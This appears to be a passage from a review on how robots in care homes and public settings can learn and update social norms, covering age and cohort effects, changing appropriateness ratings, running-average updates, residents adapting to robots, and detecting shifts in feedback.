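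Parents and their adult children may also disagree about who should see the data. Some of the only children in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* saw little need to restrict what family members could see, even images, though many would put a parent's wishes first. The older adults in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* worried about who would receive data from sensors in their homes. *A review of older adults’ acceptance of health monitoring tools* cites research in which some older people didn't want to share health data with relatives or clinicians. These studies had different participants and questions, so they can't show how large the gap is. Wearable sensors may be a compromise that suits both generations. *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices* surveyed prospective users and family caregivers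 and found a preference for wearable sensors over cameras.

Designers sometimes build an age norm into a robot. The Japanese travel-agent robot in *Hospitable Travel Agent Dialogue Robot* (2022) spoke most politely to customers aged 40 or over, because it looked like someone in their 20s or 30s. It was less formal with younger customers, for example using the suffix "-san" instead of the more deferential "-sama". Yet in *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023), older adults preferred a voice assistant with an informal style, which helped them relate it to friends and family. People may want deference from a salesperson and warmth from a companion, so the robot's role may matter as much as the listener's age.

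People's first impressions of a robot can also be misleading. In *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction* (2021), older adults and students both preferred a polite robot, but only half of the older adults could tell its levels of politeness apart. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar technology overwhelmed them. If so, some differences between age groups might disappear after a week of practice.

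### Age, period and cohort

An age gap can have three causes. People may change as they grow older, for example because they lose some of their hearing. They may keep the habits of their generation, or birth cohort. Or an event such as a pandemic may affect everyone at once (a period effect).

A single survey can't separate ageing from cohort, because everyone who is 80 in 2026 was also born around 1946. Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect, because

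birth year = survey year − age

Suppose two surveys ask people to rate a robot that starts conversations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 (the ratings are invented):

| Age | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Two explanations fit all six numbers exactly. One is that nobody changes their mind and each generation is half a point more favourable than the one born ten years earlier, so the 60-year-olds of 2026 would still give a rating of 1.0 at 70. The other is that each decade, everyone's rating falls half a point because they age and rises half a point because society is getting used to robots.

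This is a general problem. If the three causes each have a steady effect, then

rating = A × age + P × survey year + C × birth year + a constant

Adding any number k to the slopes for age and birth year, and subtracting it from the slope for survey year, changes the prediction by k × (age − survey year + birth year), which is always zero. More surveys therefore can't determine the three slopes. Interviewing the same people ten years later doesn't help either, because their age and the survey year both increase by ten. A sudden change, such as a jump that affects only people born after 1980, is easier to identify.

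The explanations matter because they lead to different predictions. If generational differences explain the table, people who are 80 in 2046 will give a rating of 1.0, as they did at 60. If ageing and changes in society explain it, they will give that rating only if society keeps becoming more favourable. If that trend stops in 2036, their rating in 2046 will be 0.5.

If there is an ageing effect, a care home planning ten years ahead can keep its robot's settings, because new residents will come to want what the present ones want. If there is a cohort effect, the home should look at the answers of people now in their 70s. If there is a period effect, neither group's present answers are a safe guide. For example, Berridge and colleagues ran their survey in June 2020, when the pandemic had made loneliness unusually prominent.

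Acceptance of monitoring seems to depend partly on ageing, or at least on illness. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, people accepted monitoring more readily when they imagined the person receiving care as very ill. The older participants thought video was acceptable only for people with advanced cognitive decline, and never pictured themselves in that condition. Discomfort with companion robots may depend more on generation, if it comes from a lack of confidence with computers. Future residents will have used computers for longer, though they can still lose that confidence through illness.

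The best way around the problem is to measure the traits that age is a proxy for, such as hearing and experience with computers, so that the robot relies less on a resident's age. For residents who can say what they want, the robot can adapt to each person and avoid the problem entirely. The home still has to predict what residents will want when it chooses the robot's starting settings and decides how the robot should act in shared rooms.

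### Twenty years and fifty years

The 90-society survey repeated questions from the 33-nation survey of 2000 to 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues compared the answers in 22 societies. The changes below are on a scale five points wide:

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
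| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Ratings for kissing, talking, singing and bargaining changed by less than 0.1 points. People mostly considered the same things inappropriate as they had twenty years earlier, but the small changes were very consistent. The rise for crying is more than half the 0.9-point difference that the same researchers' model predicts between Sweden and Ethiopia today.

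A designer couldn't have forecast these changes from the differences between countries. More individualistic societies are more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, so the researchers expected the world to become more tolerant of it as values shifted that way. Instead, their model found that norms had tightened for behaviours that people find vulgar, as well as for inconsiderate ones. They suggest that people may now count giving offence as a kind of harm. (Their discussion gives cursing as an example of tightening, although its average rating rose slightly.)

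The model adjusts for age and gender, but it does not separate the effects of cohort and period. A 27-year-old in 2023 was born later than a 27-year-old in 2001 and also answered under different circumstances. With only two surveys, it is also unclear whether the change was gradual, recent or reversed along the way.

Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, had 555 Americans rate 14 of the behaviours that Price and Bouffard's students had rated about 50 years earlier. Most ratings had fallen, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing. The researchers also asked how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour was. A combined index of these four qualities explained 64% of the variation in how much ratings had changed. When the researchers separated pleasure from the other three qualities, which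 reflect how much a behaviour bothers other people, only those three had an effect.

The general fall in ratings could partly reflect a change of sample, since the 1970s ratings came from students and the new sample was broader. The researchers reply that different groups of Americans now rate behaviours almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between groups such as the under-40s and over-40s. But a correlation compares only the pattern of ratings, and it would be perfect even if older people rated every behaviour one point lower than younger people did. The change of sample is less likely to explain the greater fall for arguing and fighting, because the groups' patterns are so similar.

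The researchers predict that people will keep becoming less tolerant of behaviour that bothers others. The study's participants did not rate robots, but robots are often loud and take up space, so a delivery robot that people put up with now may seem ruder in twenty years, unless people become more accepting of such robots as they get used to them.

### Updating with a running average

Instead of forecasting, a robot can keep learning. A common method is the running average, which has the same form as the Dempster-Shafer update described earlier:

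new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest report

With a = 0.1, each new report counts for 10% of the estimate, and every older report keeps 90% of its previous weight. After seven more reports, a report has about half its original weight (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%).

A larger a lets the robot respond faster but makes its estimate less reliable. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of s, the estimate's own standard deviation settles at s × √(a ÷ (2 − a)). With s = 1.5, that gives:

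| a | Reports until an old one loses half its weight | Margin of error | Chance that an act really rated +0.5 appears negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | ±1.2 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 7 | ±0.7 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 34 | ±0.3 | Less than 0.1% |

The second column also shows the delay after a sudden change. If residents' average rating dropped overnight from +1 to −1, the estimate would typically reach zero after about 2, 7 or 34 reports. With one report a week, the slowest setting would take eight months.

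A robot can update slowly and still keep up with the kind of change that Eriksson and colleagues measured. The rating for crying rose by about 0.0005 points a week. A robot that receives one report a week and gives each new report a weight of a = 0.02 would lag behind that trend by only 0.025 points, far less than its margin of error. Fast updating is useful when the people change. If a home replaces 30% of its residents each year, and the original residents rate an act +1 and the new ones −1, the average rating falls to about zero in two years without anyone changing their mind.

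As with the clinic's receptionist, one person who reports often can dominate the estimate. Suppose 39 residents each rate the robot's singing +1 once a month, while Mr. Olsen rates it −2 three times a day. He supplies 90 of the month's 129 reports, so the estimate settles around −1.1 and the robot stops singing. Counting only each person's latest report would give +0.9. To do this, the home would have to record who gave each rating, which some residents may dislike, and delete a resident's reports when she leaves.

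Even without anyone like Mr. Olsen, the people who report most often are unlikely to be typical. Staff pass the robot all day, while a resident with advanced dementia may never give a rating.

### When people adapt to the robot

A robot can also learn norms by watching people, but people behave differently around it, as the airport passengers did when they made room for the cleaning robots.

Suppose residents would like a robot to wait eight seconds for them to clear a doorway, but the manufacturer has set it to two. The robot times how long they take and updates its waiting time with a = 0.1. The residents see it coming and hurry, which moves their time 80% of the way towards the robot's:

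observed time = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 seconds

The robot raises its waiting time only to 2.12 seconds. Each observation closes 2% of the gap instead of 10%, so getting halfway to eight seconds takes about 34 observations instead of seven. If the residents hurried enough to match the robot completely, it would observe two seconds every time, learn nothing, and record the manufacturer's guess as the norm.

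Asking people avoids this only while their opinions stay the same. In the 90-society survey, people rated more common behaviours as more appropriate. Eriksson and colleagues note that this could be because norms shape behaviour or because people infer what is right from what is usual. If the residents' preferred wait also moved 2% of the way towards the robot's each time, the two would meet at five seconds. A survey would then correctly show that residents thought five seconds was right, but it would not show that half of the agreement came from the robot.

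It is not always bad for residents' preferences to adapt to a robot. People adjust to lifts and automatic doors, and most would not call their habits a distortion. Adaptation matters more when residents have merely given up. A care home could test whether the robot influences residents' views by setting it to wait two seconds in one corridor and six in another, chosen at random. If residents in the six-second corridor later favour longer waits than those in the other, the robot has probably influenced them. A ward with no robot would also be a useful comparison, though its residents may be judging something they have never seen.

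### When to ask again

Complaints are the quickest prompt for a revision, and the home should act at once on any about danger or distress. But as with the pavement robots, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of approval. Residents will object if a robot stops knocking too soon, but few will complain that it still knocks when they would no longer mind it entering without knocking. A robot that changed only after complaints would therefore tend to become more and more cautious.

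Software can look for changes in the reports themselves. One standard method keeps a total of how far ratings fall below what the robot expects:

new total = old total + expected rating − latest rating − allowance

The total never goes below zero, and the software alerts staff when it passes a limit. Suppose the expected rating is +1, the allowance 0.5 and the limit 9. If the true average falls to −1, the alert comes after about seven reports. If the average stays at +1 and ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the software will raise roughly one false alarm in 500 reports. But the method isn't designed to catch a fall smaller than the allowance, such as the 0.31-point fall in the rating for arguing over twenty years. A second total, for ratings above what the robot expects, would detect growing tolerance.

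Scheduled surveys can find slow changes, and they reach people who never volunteer an opinion. A single home is too small to detect such changes reliably, because with 40 different respondents each time, the margin of error for the change between two surveys is about ±0.7. An operator could reduce this to about ±0.1 by pooling answers from 50 such homes, but the pooled average would miss a change in a single home. It would make sense to survey all the homes every few years and ask new residents when they move in.

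With any of these methods, researchers can mistake a change in the question for a change in the norm. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), older adults revised their judgements within a single interview as the researchers added details. One thought it inappropriate to send her doctor information through a voice assistant, because she assumed the doctor would have to listen to the device, but she found it appropriate to send the same information in writing. Surveys should therefore repeat some questions word for word each year, and staff who receive an alert should talk to residents before changing the robot's settings.

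A person's consent can also change faster than a group's norms. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that changes in cognition, rotating staff and visiting relatives complicate an earlier agreement, and recommends simple ways to pause or narrow what a robot senses. A resident who agreed to a camera in January should be able to turn it off in March without waiting for the next survey.
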